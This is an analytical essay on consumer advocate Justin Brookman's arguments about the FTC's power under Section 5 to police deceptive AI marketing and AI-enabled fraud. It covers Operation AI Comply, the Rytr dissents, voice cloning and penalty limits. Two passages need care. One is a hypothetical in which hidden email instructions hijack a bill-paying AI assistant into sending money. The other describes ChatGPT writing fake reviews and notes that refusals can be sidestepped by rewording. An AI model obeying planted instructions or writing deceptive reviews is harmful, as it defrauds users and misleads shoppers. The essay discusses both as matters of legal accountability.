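# Justin Brookman on the FTC's power to police AI harms and deception

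## Brookman's background and the law he relies on

Justin Brookman is a lawyer and consumer advocate who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumer protection laws. He has twice told the Senate that most AI-enabled fraud already breaks the law. He relies most on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for general consumer protection and competition, enforces it. Brookman complains that the agency has too few staff and penalties to make the ban effective, and that companies selling AI tools do too little to keep scammers from using them.

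### Brookman's work

Before he became an advocate on AI, Brookman spent years bringing and supporting the kind of case he now calls for. Consumer Reports wrote when it hired him that he had risen to head the Internet Bureau in the New York Attorney General's office, then run consumer privacy work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. He was policy director of the FTC's Office of Technology Research and Investigation from August 2015 to August 2017, according to The Org's directory profile *Justin Brookman*.

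That office was a few months old when he arrived. It was created on March 23, 2015, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation*. It replaced a mobile technology unit and was part of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which brings the agency's deception and unfairness cases. The FTC said the office would supply research and investigative techniques on subjects such as connected cars, smart homes, new payment methods and "algorithmic transparency". Brookman published research there on cross-device tracking (following one person from phone to laptop), smartphone security and internet-connected household devices. He also helped start and investigate cases against data brokers and digital tracking companies. So, well before generative AI raised the same problem, he had used Section 5 on products that the statute doesn't mention.

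Brookman began at Consumer Reports as director of consumer privacy and technology policy for its advocacy arm, then called Consumers Union. His Consumer Reports biography, *Justin Brookman*, describes his job as using the organization's research to find gaps in privacy, security and technology law.

Brookman sets out his views on AI and the FTC mainly in three texts. On November 4, 2024, Consumer Reports filed a comment, signed by Brookman and his colleagues Matt Schwartz and Grace Gedye, supporting an FTC settlement with Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Two weeks later he gave his Senate testimony, Brookman (2024), *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of that hearing (2025) adds his spoken statement and written answers to senators. In May 2025 he testified to a Senate Judiciary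 subcommittee on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people. Brookman (2025), *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, reuses long passages from the first testimony. Its additions include a Consumer Reports study of voice-cloning products, a call for whistleblower protections and opposition to a moratorium on state laws. He gave both testimonies on behalf of Consumer Reports, so they set out the organization's positions as well as his own.

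### How the FTC works

Congress created the FTC in the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914). Five commissioners run it. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent for seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The act allows the President to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". That wording has been at the center of the dispute over the agency's independence since 2025.

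Section 5 covers most of the economy, but not banks, federal credit unions, airlines or common carriers such as telephone companies. The act's definition of a corporation also includes only bodies that do business for their own profit or that of their members. A company selling AI subscriptions is clearly covered. The FTC's powers are civil, so if its staff find evidence of a crime, the agency passes it to the Attorney General, who decides whether to prosecute.

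A consumer protection case usually begins in private. Staff send the company a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, testimony or written answers, and a company that objects can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. The Commission needs "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law before it issues a complaint. The FTC (2025) explains in an overview of its powers that the next steps depend largely on whether the company contests the complaint.

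A company that chooses to settle signs a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge that order in court. The Commission normally publishes the proposed order for thirty days of public comment, then decides whether to make it final. Consumer Reports submitted its comment on Rytr through this process.

A company that contests the charges goes before an administrative law judge in a hearing that resembles a trial. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, who also issued the complaint. If the company loses there, it can go to a federal court of appeals. The Commission can also skip its internal process and ask a federal district court for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the act.

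A company that violates a final FTC order can face a civil penalty for each violation, whereas most first-time violations of Section 5 carry no penalty. The Commission has two main ways to seek penalties for first-time violations. It can write a trade regulation rule, a binding rule that defines a specific unfair or deceptive practice, and then seek penalties from anyone who knowingly breaks it. Or it can win a contested administrative case and use the resulting order against other companies that knowingly do the same thing. The act excludes consent orders from this second method, so an FTC settlement with one AI company may serve as a warning to its competitors but does not expose them to fines.

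The Commission can reopen an order and change or cancel it if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it.

### Deception

Section 5 outlaws deceptive practices without defining them. The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) drew three elements from its earlier decisions and those of the courts. Two commissioners dissented.

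1. There must be a representation, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find anyone who actually fell for it. Silence can count too, if the missing information would have corrected a false impression.
2. The FTC judges the practice from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A seller does not answer for every foolish misreading: the letter borrows an example from a 1963 case about the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is how an ordinary member of that group would react. An advertisement with two reasonable meanings, one of them false, is still deceptive, and accurate fine print may not rescue a false headline.
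3. The claim or omission must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and generally presumes the same of information about a product's safety, effectiveness or cost. It does not ask for separate proof of injury, on the reasoning that people who would have chosen differently have already suffered one.

Suppose a company sells a phone app that identifies wild mushrooms from a photograph. Its advertisements promise that the app is right 99 times in 100, but in the company's own tests it was right only 70 times in 100. The claim is false, a reasonable forager would believe it, and it concerns both safety and whether the product works. All three elements are therefore present even if no one has yet eaten a misidentified mushroom. The FTC generally does not act against boasts that ordinary buyers do not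 take seriously, such as a slogan calling the app "the forager's best friend." But it once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in advertisements for a television antenna, because the seller's other claims were so inflated that buyers might have believed this one too.

None of this depends on the product using AI. The legal argument in the mushroom case would be the same if the company had sold a printed guidebook with an invented accuracy figure on the cover, which is why false claims about AI products are the easy part of Brookman's argument.

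### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the seller never says anything false. Here Congress did supply a definition, in the provision codified as 15 U.S.C. 45(n), and framed it as a limit on the agency. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if three things are true:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
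3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The Commission may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its finding. So it could not condemn an AI product simply because it conflicts with a policy the commissioners favor.

The maker of an AI assistant that pays household bills from customers' bank accounts may break Section 5 even if it advertises the product with perfect honesty. Suppose the maker knows that a stranger can hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to send money to a new account. Asking the customer to confirm the first payment to any new recipient would stop nearly all of these thefts and would take a programmer a few days to add, but the maker leaves it out. Customers lose money because of a flaw they have no practical way of seeing, and their only benefit is a few saved taps on a screen.

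Small changes to the facts would make that case much harder. If the maker had explained the danger clearly and offered a confirmation setting that customers chose to turn off, it could argue that they could have avoided the loss. If the only effective safeguard made the assistant useless for paying bills, the FTC might fail to prove the third part of the test. Brookman reads that part as a limit on what the law requires of companies. He says the FTC steps in when a company fails to take cost-effective measures against a greater risk of harm, but doesn't expect companies to spend without limit on pursuing wrongdoers. This makes the unfairness test flexible but laborious. The agency can prove the mushroom case by comparing an advertised number with test results, but to prove the bill-paying case it has to estimate harm, work out what customers could have known, and put some value on convenience.

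A company can also break Section 5 by supplying others with the means to mislead consumers, under a doctrine called means and instrumentalities. For example, a printer that sells fake safety certificates to appliance shops could violate Section 5 even if it never deals with shoppers. The doctrine is harder to apply to an AI tool because, unlike a fake certificate, the tool may also have honest uses.

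### What Brookman disputes

Brookman told the Senate in 2024 that "scams and fraud are already illegal," and he repeated the sentence in 2025. He was referring to state and criminal law as well as Section 5. Someone who uses AI to clone a grandson's voice and ask his grandmother for bail money is committing fraud, just as they would be if they imitated the voice themselves.

Brookman says AI changes the cost and quality of deception. He cites research by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues on spear phishing, in which fraudulent messages are tailored to their targets with personal details. They found that freely available AI services cut the cost of each message from $4.60 to 12 cents. He also cites FTC figures for 2023 showing 853,935 reports of impostor scams, about a fifth of which involved lost money, for a total of $2.7 billion. The FTC figures are weaker evidence because they cover impostors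 of every kind, including those who used only a telephone, so they show how large the problem was but not how much of it AI caused.

Brookman opens both testimonies by crediting AI with "massive societal benefits", and in the 2025 testimony he names live translation, self-driving vehicles and better medical diagnosis. He also expects AI to help against scams by improving spam filters, identifying bad actors and warning people about suspicious messages. Consumer Reports uses AI to answer members' questions about products, among other things, and has used machine learning to look for racial discrimination in car insurance prices. Even voice cloning, which worries him as much as any AI product, has what he calls legitimate uses in audio editing, film dubbing and narration. These benefits matter legally because the unfairness test requires the FTC to weigh them against the harm.

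He is less certain about how the law applies to the companies whose tools and platforms scammers use. Most scammers, he points out, use commercial AI products, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. The scammers are often anonymous or overseas, beyond the practical reach of American authorities. He therefore wants toolmakers, and the platforms that host fraudulent content, to carry some responsibility for preventing abuse. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked him about this, he replied in the hearing record that platforms "likely already have such obligations" under Section 5, and added that new legislation could make the duty clearer. His caution is reasonable, since his own testimony acknowledges that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often shields platforms from responsibility for illegal content they host, which makes any Section 5 duty harder to enforce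 against them.

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five enforcement actions involving AI. Brookman called them "unlikely to meaningfully stem" the wave of AI-powered fraud.

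## Operation AI Comply and the limits of case-by-case enforcement

In four of the five Operation AI Comply cases, the FTC accused a company of misleading its own customers about what an AI product would do for them. The fifth was against Rytr, whose tool could help subscribers deceive other people. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said when the FTC announced the cases that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books," and Brookman agrees that existing law applies to AI.

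### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." It told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time." It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of state and federal law, using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that the website check did not work and that the chatbot was no substitute for a lawyer.

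Under long-standing FTC policy, a company that makes a factual claim about performance also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC could therefore show that DoNotPay's claims were misleading without proving that its chatbot wrote worse documents than a lawyer would. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's, and it had not hired or retained any attorneys.

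The company made specific promises about lawsuits and valid documents, which a person with a legal problem could easily believe. A reasonable consumer might still have taken "robot lawyer" as a joke, and the promise to replace the "$200-billion-dollar legal industry" sounds like a boast. The specific claims were also material because they were express statements about whether the product worked, and a customer who relied on a badly drafted document could lose a legal claim as well as the subscription fee.

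All five commissioners voted for the complaint. DoNotPay settled, so no court has ruled on this reasoning. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It may not claim without evidence that it can substitute for any professional service. The Commission made the order final in February 2025.

### The business-opportunity schemes

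Ascend, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine all sold people online stores, with the promise that AI would help make the stores profitable.

Ascend charged tens of thousands of dollars to set up a store and required customers to spend tens of thousands more on inventory. It promised a five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC alleged that almost no one earned that much and that customers lost at least $25 million. It also accused Ascend of pressing customers to delete bad reviews and threatening to withhold its "guaranteed buyback" from those who posted them.

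FBA Machine started as Passive Scaling and rebranded in 2023 after customers demanded refunds and sued. The FTC put customers' losses at more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made stores for up to $35,000. It advertised earnings of $10,000 a month, and the FTC said the company had no evidence to support that claim.

Federal courts temporarily halted all three schemes and appointed receivers to run them. The owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders, Peter Prusinowski, agreed in May 2025 to stop selling business opportunities and hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC's list of AI cases.

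The legal argument would again be the same without AI. *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025), by the law firm Benesch, describes the AI label as a "hook" that made old get-rich-quick schemes more credible.

### AI marketing cases after the change of administration

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, became chair in January 2025. He had voted against the Rytr case but in favor of the other four, and under him the agency has kept bringing cases like those four.

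One of them closely resembles the mushroom app. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC found that it was right 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. The company had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and it did poorly on anything else. The final order of August 2025 requires no payment, but Workado must have reliable evidence for its accuracy claims, notify customers and report to the FTC for four years.

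Click Profit was another seller of supposedly automated online stores. Benesch reports that a fifth of its customers made no money after hosting fees, and another third made less than $2,500. The FTC won judgments of more than $20 million against its founders. The agency also sued Air AI, which told small businesses that its software could replace their customer-service staff and earn them tens of thousands of dollars within months. In January 2026, the FTC resolved a case against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"*, 2026).

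In May 2026 the FTC acted against three marketing companies over a tool called "Active Listening". *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims* (Gordon and Lawrence, 2026) reports that one of them, Cox Media Group, wanted customers to believe it was the reason people see ads for things they have just been talking about. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth case since 2024 about "AI washing", or exaggerating what a product's AI can do. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses.

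So the FTC can bring this kind of case under either party. But these cases concern how companies advertise AI, and Brookman worries most about people using it to commit fraud. Stopping Workado from inflating an accuracy figure does very little for a grandmother who gets a call from a cloned voice. Even many more such cases would do little to stop the scams he described to the Senate.

### Staff

Brookman told the Senate in November 2024 that there was "not enough deterrence against potential scammers," and he repeated the passage in May 2025. His reasons were that the authorities catch too few wrongdoers and that those they catch lose too little.

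His evidence for the first is the agency's size. The FTC had 1,746 full-time-equivalent employees in 1979 and 1,292 in the figures Brookman used in 2024, although the economy had nearly tripled. By May 2025 the number was 1,221, and Ferguson had told Congress to expect further cuts through early retirement, buyouts and possibly layoffs. Brookman added that deeper cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares some of the FTC's responsibilities, would give the FTC more work.

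The FTC had 1,225 employees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the latest full year in its staffing table. Ferguson wanted about 1,100, a 15% cut from the level at the start of that fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). The agency requested exactly 1,100 in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). "We can accomplish the mission with 1,100 employees," Ferguson told a House panel, as Jody Godoy reported for Reuters.

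The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent to Congress in April 2026, requests 1,183 posts and $426.7 million, up from the $383.6 million Congress provided for 2026. This only modestly supports Brookman's case. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and for hiring antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. That spending would not necessarily help with consumer fraud. Only 583 of the posts are for consumer protection, and those employees also handle robocalls, children's privacy, hidden fees and all other consumer protection matters.

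The comparison with 1979 is striking but crude. Brookman says that staffing had been roughly flat for fourteen years before his first testimony, so most of the fall came well before generative AI. An investigator with modern software can also search far more documents than one could in 1979. The figures show that the FTC can investigate only a small fraction of the frauds people report to it, but not how many investigators would be enough.

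### Penalties and refunds

Brookman's second reason is that even a company that loses may pay little. Most first-time violations of Section 5 carry no civil penalty because Congress wrote the ban in very general terms and attached fines mainly to more specific commands, such as orders and trade regulation rules, which give a company clear notice of what it must not do. A company that has broken only the general ban may not have had that notice, so the usual first response is an order to stop.

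For about forty years, courts read the FTC's power to seek injunctions under Section 13(b) to include orders to refund customers or give up profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading, holding that a power to seek injunctions, which concern future conduct, does not include a power to recover money for past conduct. The case involved a payday lender, Scott Tucker, whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The Court also noted that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the act, with conditions that the FTC could avoid by using Section 13(b).

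Section 19 sets those conditions. It lets the FTC go straight to court for refunds if a company has broken a trade regulation rule. Without a rule violation, the process is much longer. If DoNotPay had refused to settle, the FTC would have had to win its administrative case and defend the order through any appeal. Only then could it have sued for refunds in federal court, where it would have had to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Section 19 also generally bars the agency from recovering money for conduct more than three years before it began its case.

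The three business-opportunity cases were easier in this respect, because the FTC already had a Business Opportunity Rule and accused the sellers of breaking it. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did, but a company has less reason to offer much if the FTC's alternative is years of litigation.

The FTC's Republican leaders and Brookman want much the same change to Section 13(b). The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) accepts that the Court "correctly recognized" the section's limits and asks Congress to change the law. Commissioner Mark Meador told senators in April 2026 about a case over the distribution of nonconsensual intimate images, in which the FTC stopped the conduct but could not obtain what would have been millions of dollars for the victims, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. Ferguson said he had been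 asking Congress for a fix since his confirmation hearing in 2023.

After that hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced her bill to restore the power, joined by four other Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Protection Remedies Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S. 4311, went to the Commerce Committee. It would let courts order refunds and the surrender of profits for both past and continuing violations, and it would cover anticompetitive conduct as well as fraud. Three House Democrats introduced a House counterpart on July 30, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026). An earlier version of the House bill passed the House in the 2021–22 Congress but never became law.

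Critics of Cantwell's 2022 bill objected that it would let the FTC claim money for violations up to ten years old, far beyond the three years Section 19 allows. The longer period matters more to an established company in a dispute over ambiguous advertising than to a scammer, which helps explain why Congress has not passed a law even though both parties have supported the goal.

The refund totals that Cantwell's supporters cite overstate the effect of *AMG*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers* says the FTC returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the five years before the ruling and $2 billion in the five years after. Volkswagen alone repaid car buyers more than $9.5 billion in the earlier period over its "clean diesel" advertising, so one unusual case probably accounts for most of the difference. Amazon agreed in 2025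 to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty, and most of those refunds are still to come, so a single case could also swing the totals the other way.

Restoring Section 13(b) would not help when a company no longer has the money. Air AI's settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators could not pay it. CFO Dive reports that they will pay $50,000, less than a third of one percent of the judgment.

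### Evidence on deterrence

Brookman supports his claim about deterrence with the FTC's staffing figures and the limits on its remedies. He does not cite a study of whether FTC cases change the behavior of other companies or scammers. His claim rests on the inference that people will risk breaking a law if they are unlikely to face a case and would lose little if they did.

Reported fraud losses rose from $5.8 billion in 2021 to $15.9 billion in 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Weak deterrence could explain the increase, but so could better tools for scammers, more scammers working from abroad, or victims becoming more willing to report their losses. A better test of deterrence would compare AI companies' advertising claims before and after the 2024 cases, preferably alongside those of a similar industry that the FTC had not targeted.

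Brookman's argument for more staff and stronger penalties is most convincing for the companies that sell AI tools and host fraudulent content. A company like Workado is easy to find and wants to keep its customers, so a real prospect of fines would probably make it check its numbers. An anonymous caller overseas has little to fear from the FTC, whether the agency employs 1,200 people or 1,700.

### What a rule changes

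A trade regulation rule can add penalties without an act of Congress. In August 2024 the FTC issued one on fake reviews. Among other things, it bars businesses from creating or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product, including AI-written reviews. A knowing violation can bring a penalty of up to $51,744.

If a shop owner posted 100 fake reviews of a mattress, the FTC could use Section 5 alone to order the owner to stop, but it would have to take the long route through Section 19 to get customers their money back. Under the rule, the maximum penalty would be more than $5 million. A court would almost certainly impose far less, since it must consider factors such as the owner's ability to pay, but even a small part of that sum could wipe out the profit from the reviews. The FTC could also seek refunds directly. The rule would therefore make each case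 more expensive for the owner without requiring the agency to hire more lawyers.

The FTC has to show that a practice is widespread before it can regulate it this way, which was not hard for fake reviews. Brookman told the Senate about one study that classed 39 percent of online reviews as false and another that put the figure closer to 30 percent. These estimates depend heavily on how researchers decide that a review is fake, but even the lower one would make fake reviews common.

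Consumer Reports has also asked for a much broader rule. In January 2022, it and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, proposed that the FTC use its unfairness power to require data minimization, which means that a company may collect, use, share and keep personal data only as far as is reasonably necessary to provide what the customer asked for. Brookman connects this to fraud because scams work better when the scammer knows something about the target, and data brokers sell detailed profiles to anyone who will pay. People can hardly avoid harm from a broker they have never heard of, so the proposal has a plausible basis in the unfairness test. It would be harder to prove that the harm outweighs the benefits for every use of data that the rule would ban.

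Rules of this kind are slow to make because of procedures Congress set in 1975. The FTC must first publish a notice describing the problem and ask for comments. It must then publish a proposed rule, with an analysis of its costs and benefits, and take comments again. Interested parties can ask for a hearing and may be able to cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. Companies can challenge the final rule in a court of appeals. The fake reviews rule took about 21 months from the first notice to the final text, even though hardly anyone defends fake reviews. The FTC began a rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security in August 2022. Consumer Reports filed comments that November, but the agency had not proposed a rule by the time Khan left.

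### The case for proceeding case by case

Kelley Drye reports that Ferguson describes the FTC as a "law enforcer" and not a "general economic regulator." He told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that he was focused on "[v]igorous enforcement" rather than rulemaking, according to *Privacy, AI, and Consumer Protection Takeaways from FTC Chairman's House Testimony*. At the Senate hearing in 2026, he said that a rule on AI and algorithmic pricing that the agency had considered under President Biden would have imposed "staggering" compliance costs. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, warned at the same hearing against extending the agency's role into AI regulation.

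There is a good practical argument for this position. In a case, the FTC can investigate the effects of one product, and a mistaken order binds only one company. A rule binds everyone at once, including companies that have never misled anyone, and the people who write it have to guess what products will look like when it takes effect. The Consumer Reports and EPIC proposal came out ten months before ChatGPT, and case-by-case enforcement would have let the agency wait to see how companies used the technology.

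But the companies can also wait to see what the FTC does, since a settlement with one of them does not expose its competitors to fines. Cases deter best if the FTC can bring many of them or take a lot of money in each, and Brookman argues that it can do neither.

The current FTC accepts some rules. Its rule on deceptive fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging took effect in May 2025, and in March 2026 it asked for comments on a possible rule about rental housing fees. A business can comply with a fee rule by showing the full price at the start. A data minimization rule would be harder to apply, because nearly every company with customer records would have to decide which records it needs, and the FTC would have to challenge the companies that decided wrongly.

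## When an AI company answers for its customers' fraud

Brookman defended the FTC's case against Rytr by arguing that a company commits an unfair practice under Section 5 if it can foresee how criminals will abuse its product, could cheaply make the abuse harder, and does nothing. This argument applies to much more than fake reviews. He made it most fully in Consumer Reports' *Rytr LLC; File No. 232-3052* (2024), a comment he signed with Schwartz and Gedye.

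### From stolen data to forged checks

The argument starts with data security. Since 2005 the FTC has brought nearly a hundred cases against companies that left personal information open to attackers. BJ's Wholesale Club and the shoe retailer DSW settled two of the first. In August 2024 the agency accused the security camera maker Verkada of failing to keep attackers out of its customers' video feeds. In these cases a criminal does the direct harm, and the FTC treats the company's failure to prepare for it as unfair. Most of the companies settled, so courts have seldom tested the theory, but in 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham over thefts by hackers.

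The analogy with AI is imperfect. A shop that loses card numbers has failed to protect its customers from an intruder. Someone who abuses an AI tool is usually a customer using the product largely as designed, and the victim may never have heard of the company. Brookman therefore also relies on a case about a company whose users committed the fraud.

From 2000 to 2006, users of the website Qchex could create a check by entering a routing number, an account number, a payee and an amount. Qchex then emailed the check or printed and mailed it. For most of that time it did not make users prove that the account was theirs, so anyone who had copied the numbers off another person's check could draw on that person's account. Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud over the six years, and the FTC was among the victims. The frozen accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than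 $402 million, more than half the value of all checks drawn through the site.

In 2005 Qchex began depositing a few cents in a user's account and asking the user to report the exact amount. But it tested only one account per user, and it exempted older accounts and all emailed checks. The program ended in April 2006, when the payment processor canceled its contract.

A district court ordered Qchex to give up $535,358 in revenue and to stop issuing checks without proper verification. On appeal, the company argued that its users, not Qchex, had created the checks. Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2010) rejected this argument for a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* By the same logic, she wrote, a publisher does not create books, because an author supplies the words. She also held that the FTC did not have to prove the company actually knew of the harm, as long as the injury was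 a predictable consequence of what it did.

The Qchex ruling supports Brookman, but it is narrower than his comment suggests. Qchex had received thousands of complaints, and its president testified that he had expected fraud from the beginning. McKeown stressed that the company caused harm "through its own deeds," by making and delivering the checks, and she took no position on whether Section 5 covers a company that merely helps someone else commit fraud. An AI company that had received no warnings, or that left its users to deliver the fraudulent material, could argue that the ruling does not apply to it. Since the *AMG* ruling, the FTC can no longer use Section 13(b) to recover a company's revenue, as it did with Qchex.

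### How much a company must do

Brookman wants AI companies to adopt safeguards that are worth their cost, not to pay for every crime that someone commits with their products. If checking new accounts would cost a company $100,000 a year and prevent $3 million in thefts, skipping the check would probably be unfair. If the check would prevent only $20,000 in thefts, or would drive away most honest customers, the company could reasonably skip it.

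In Brookman's account, the duty grows with the severity of the possible harm and the likelihood that people will use the product to cause it. Qchex gave strangers access to bank accounts, so it had to confirm who controlled the accounts and act on complaints. But a company has to estimate these risks before launch, while the FTC judges the estimate after something has gone wrong.

### Rytr's review generator

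From April 2021, one of the 43 functions in Rytr's writing assistant generated testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2024), a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. Twenty-four subscribers generated more than 10,000 each. One generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, and another generated over 83,000 for moving and packing services.

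Consumer Reports considered this an easy case under the unfairness test. Fake reviews lead shoppers to buy worse products, and shoppers can't avoid the harm because the reviews look real. The benefits were slight, since an honest customer would have to delete the invented details and add their own. Consumer Reports thought Rytr should at least have capped the number of reviews for any one product and watched for abuse.

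The volume of reviews is the best evidence for this view, because nobody could form honest opinions of 1,200 replica handbags and watches a day. But Consumer Reports overstated how little control customers had. It wrote that Rytr "did not even allow customers to add their own details or anecdotes," whereas the FTC described a form that accepted keywords and phrases and had a "creativity" setting that went down to "none."

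### Voice cloning tools

Voice cloning has more legitimate uses than Rytr's review feature, and it can do more damage. Brookman told senators about the managing director of a British energy company who wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought he was speaking to his boss.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six voice cloning products. Four had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Their customers only had to declare that they had the right to use the voice.

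The first two parts of the unfairness test are fairly easy to meet here. A family can lose thousands of dollars to a convincing call, and neither the person who answers the phone nor the person whose voice the scammer copied has any dealings with the cloning company. The third part is harder because voice cloning has real benefits in film dubbing and narration. But the FTC would have to show that leaving out a consent check does more harm than good, not that voice cloning does overall.

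A company could, for example, ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence and compare the recording with the uploaded clip. If two of the six sellers in the study can run some kind of check, the other four will struggle to argue that every check is impractical. A declaration of consent is also weaker than the few-cent deposits that did not protect Qchex from liability.

A strict check would still block some honest work, such as a documentary that recreates a dead person's voice, and determined scammers would get around a loose one. The study also did not measure how many scams began with these six products, so it is better evidence that safeguards are feasible than that they would prevent much fraud.

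### ChatGPT

Brookman and his colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of Ruta, a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington. It wrote all ten, praising particular dishes, the decor and the service. These reviews would mislead a diner who trusted them, just as Rytr's would.

Even so, Consumer Reports called ChatGPT a harder case. People use it for such a wide range of tasks that its developer would have to spend far more to anticipate each abuse, and a poorly designed restriction could block valuable uses that no one has thought of yet. OpenAI also had some limits on misuse already. Consumer Reports still saw a "strong case" for at least some measures against fake reviews but did not say how many.

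OpenAI could easily make ChatGPT refuse any request for a "fake" review, but a dishonest restaurant owner could get around this by leaving out the word. The request would then look much like one from a real diner who wanted help with the wording. Limiting how many reviews one account could write about the same business would probably work better, because a real diner needs only one, but it would not stop an owner who opened several accounts.

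According to a footnote in the comment, Section 5 did not govern OpenAI because it was a nonprofit. That was doubtful even in 2024, because OpenAI sold ChatGPT through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, and the FTC had reportedly begun investigating the company in 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which seeks profit for shareholders while also pursuing a stated public purpose. The nonprofit still controls the subsidiary, but the subsidiary now clearly falls within the FTC Act's definition of a corporation.

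### The dispute over Rytr

The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed settlement on September 25, 2024, with its two Republican commissioners dissenting. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) argued against the charge that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities of deception. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued against the unfairness charge. Consumer Reports replied to both on November 4.

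They disagreed first about whether the tool had legitimate uses. Ferguson accepted that Section 5 forbids selling a product with no reasonable use except deception or unfairness, such as the punchboards that shops once used for illegal lotteries. He wrote that he "might agree" with the case if Rytr's tool were like that, so the dispute was mainly about facts. He thought people could use the tool for a first draft. Holyoak suggested that the line about shedding in the dog shampoo review might remind an owner that their dog had been shedding more. Consumer Reports answered that Rytr's website had advertised reviews in four easy steps, none of which was editing. Evidence of what subscribers did with their drafts could have helped settle the question, but the FTC offered none.

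Ferguson also warned that the FTC's theory would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. The comparison is weak because Rytr, unlike a pencil, supplied the false details itself, such as the story about a dog's coat, much as Qchex made the checks. Neither dissent discusses Qchex.

Ferguson and Consumer Reports disagreed less about knowledge than they seemed to. Ferguson accepted that "reason to know" was enough, although he ended by writing that the government must show that the defendant "knew." Consumer Reports criticized him for requiring knowledge when the law requires only reason to know. They actually disagreed about what the company must have reason to know. Ferguson meant that the customer will use the product to break the law, while Consumer Reports meant only that consumers may be deceived. Consumer Reports relied on a phrase from the FTC's 1999 *Shell Oil* decision, which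 fits Rytr imperfectly because it concerned a company passing on a false statement. The software trade association SIIA went further than Ferguson in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), calling for both active participation and knowledge of wrongdoing.

Whether Rytr had reason to know was a question of fact. Consumer Reports pointed to a subscriber who generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name appeared in the subscriber's email address, which is hard to explain innocently. But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had noticed, or that victims had complained to the company, as they had to Qchex.

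Both dissenters objected that the FTC had not identified a single published review. Consumer Reports replied that Section 5 covers practices "likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury," but it cited the wrong provision, 15 U.S.C. 45(a)(4)(A)(i). That provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, extends the FTC's authority to practices involving foreign commerce that injure people in the United States. The legal point still holds, because the general unfairness test in section 45(n) also covers a practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury.

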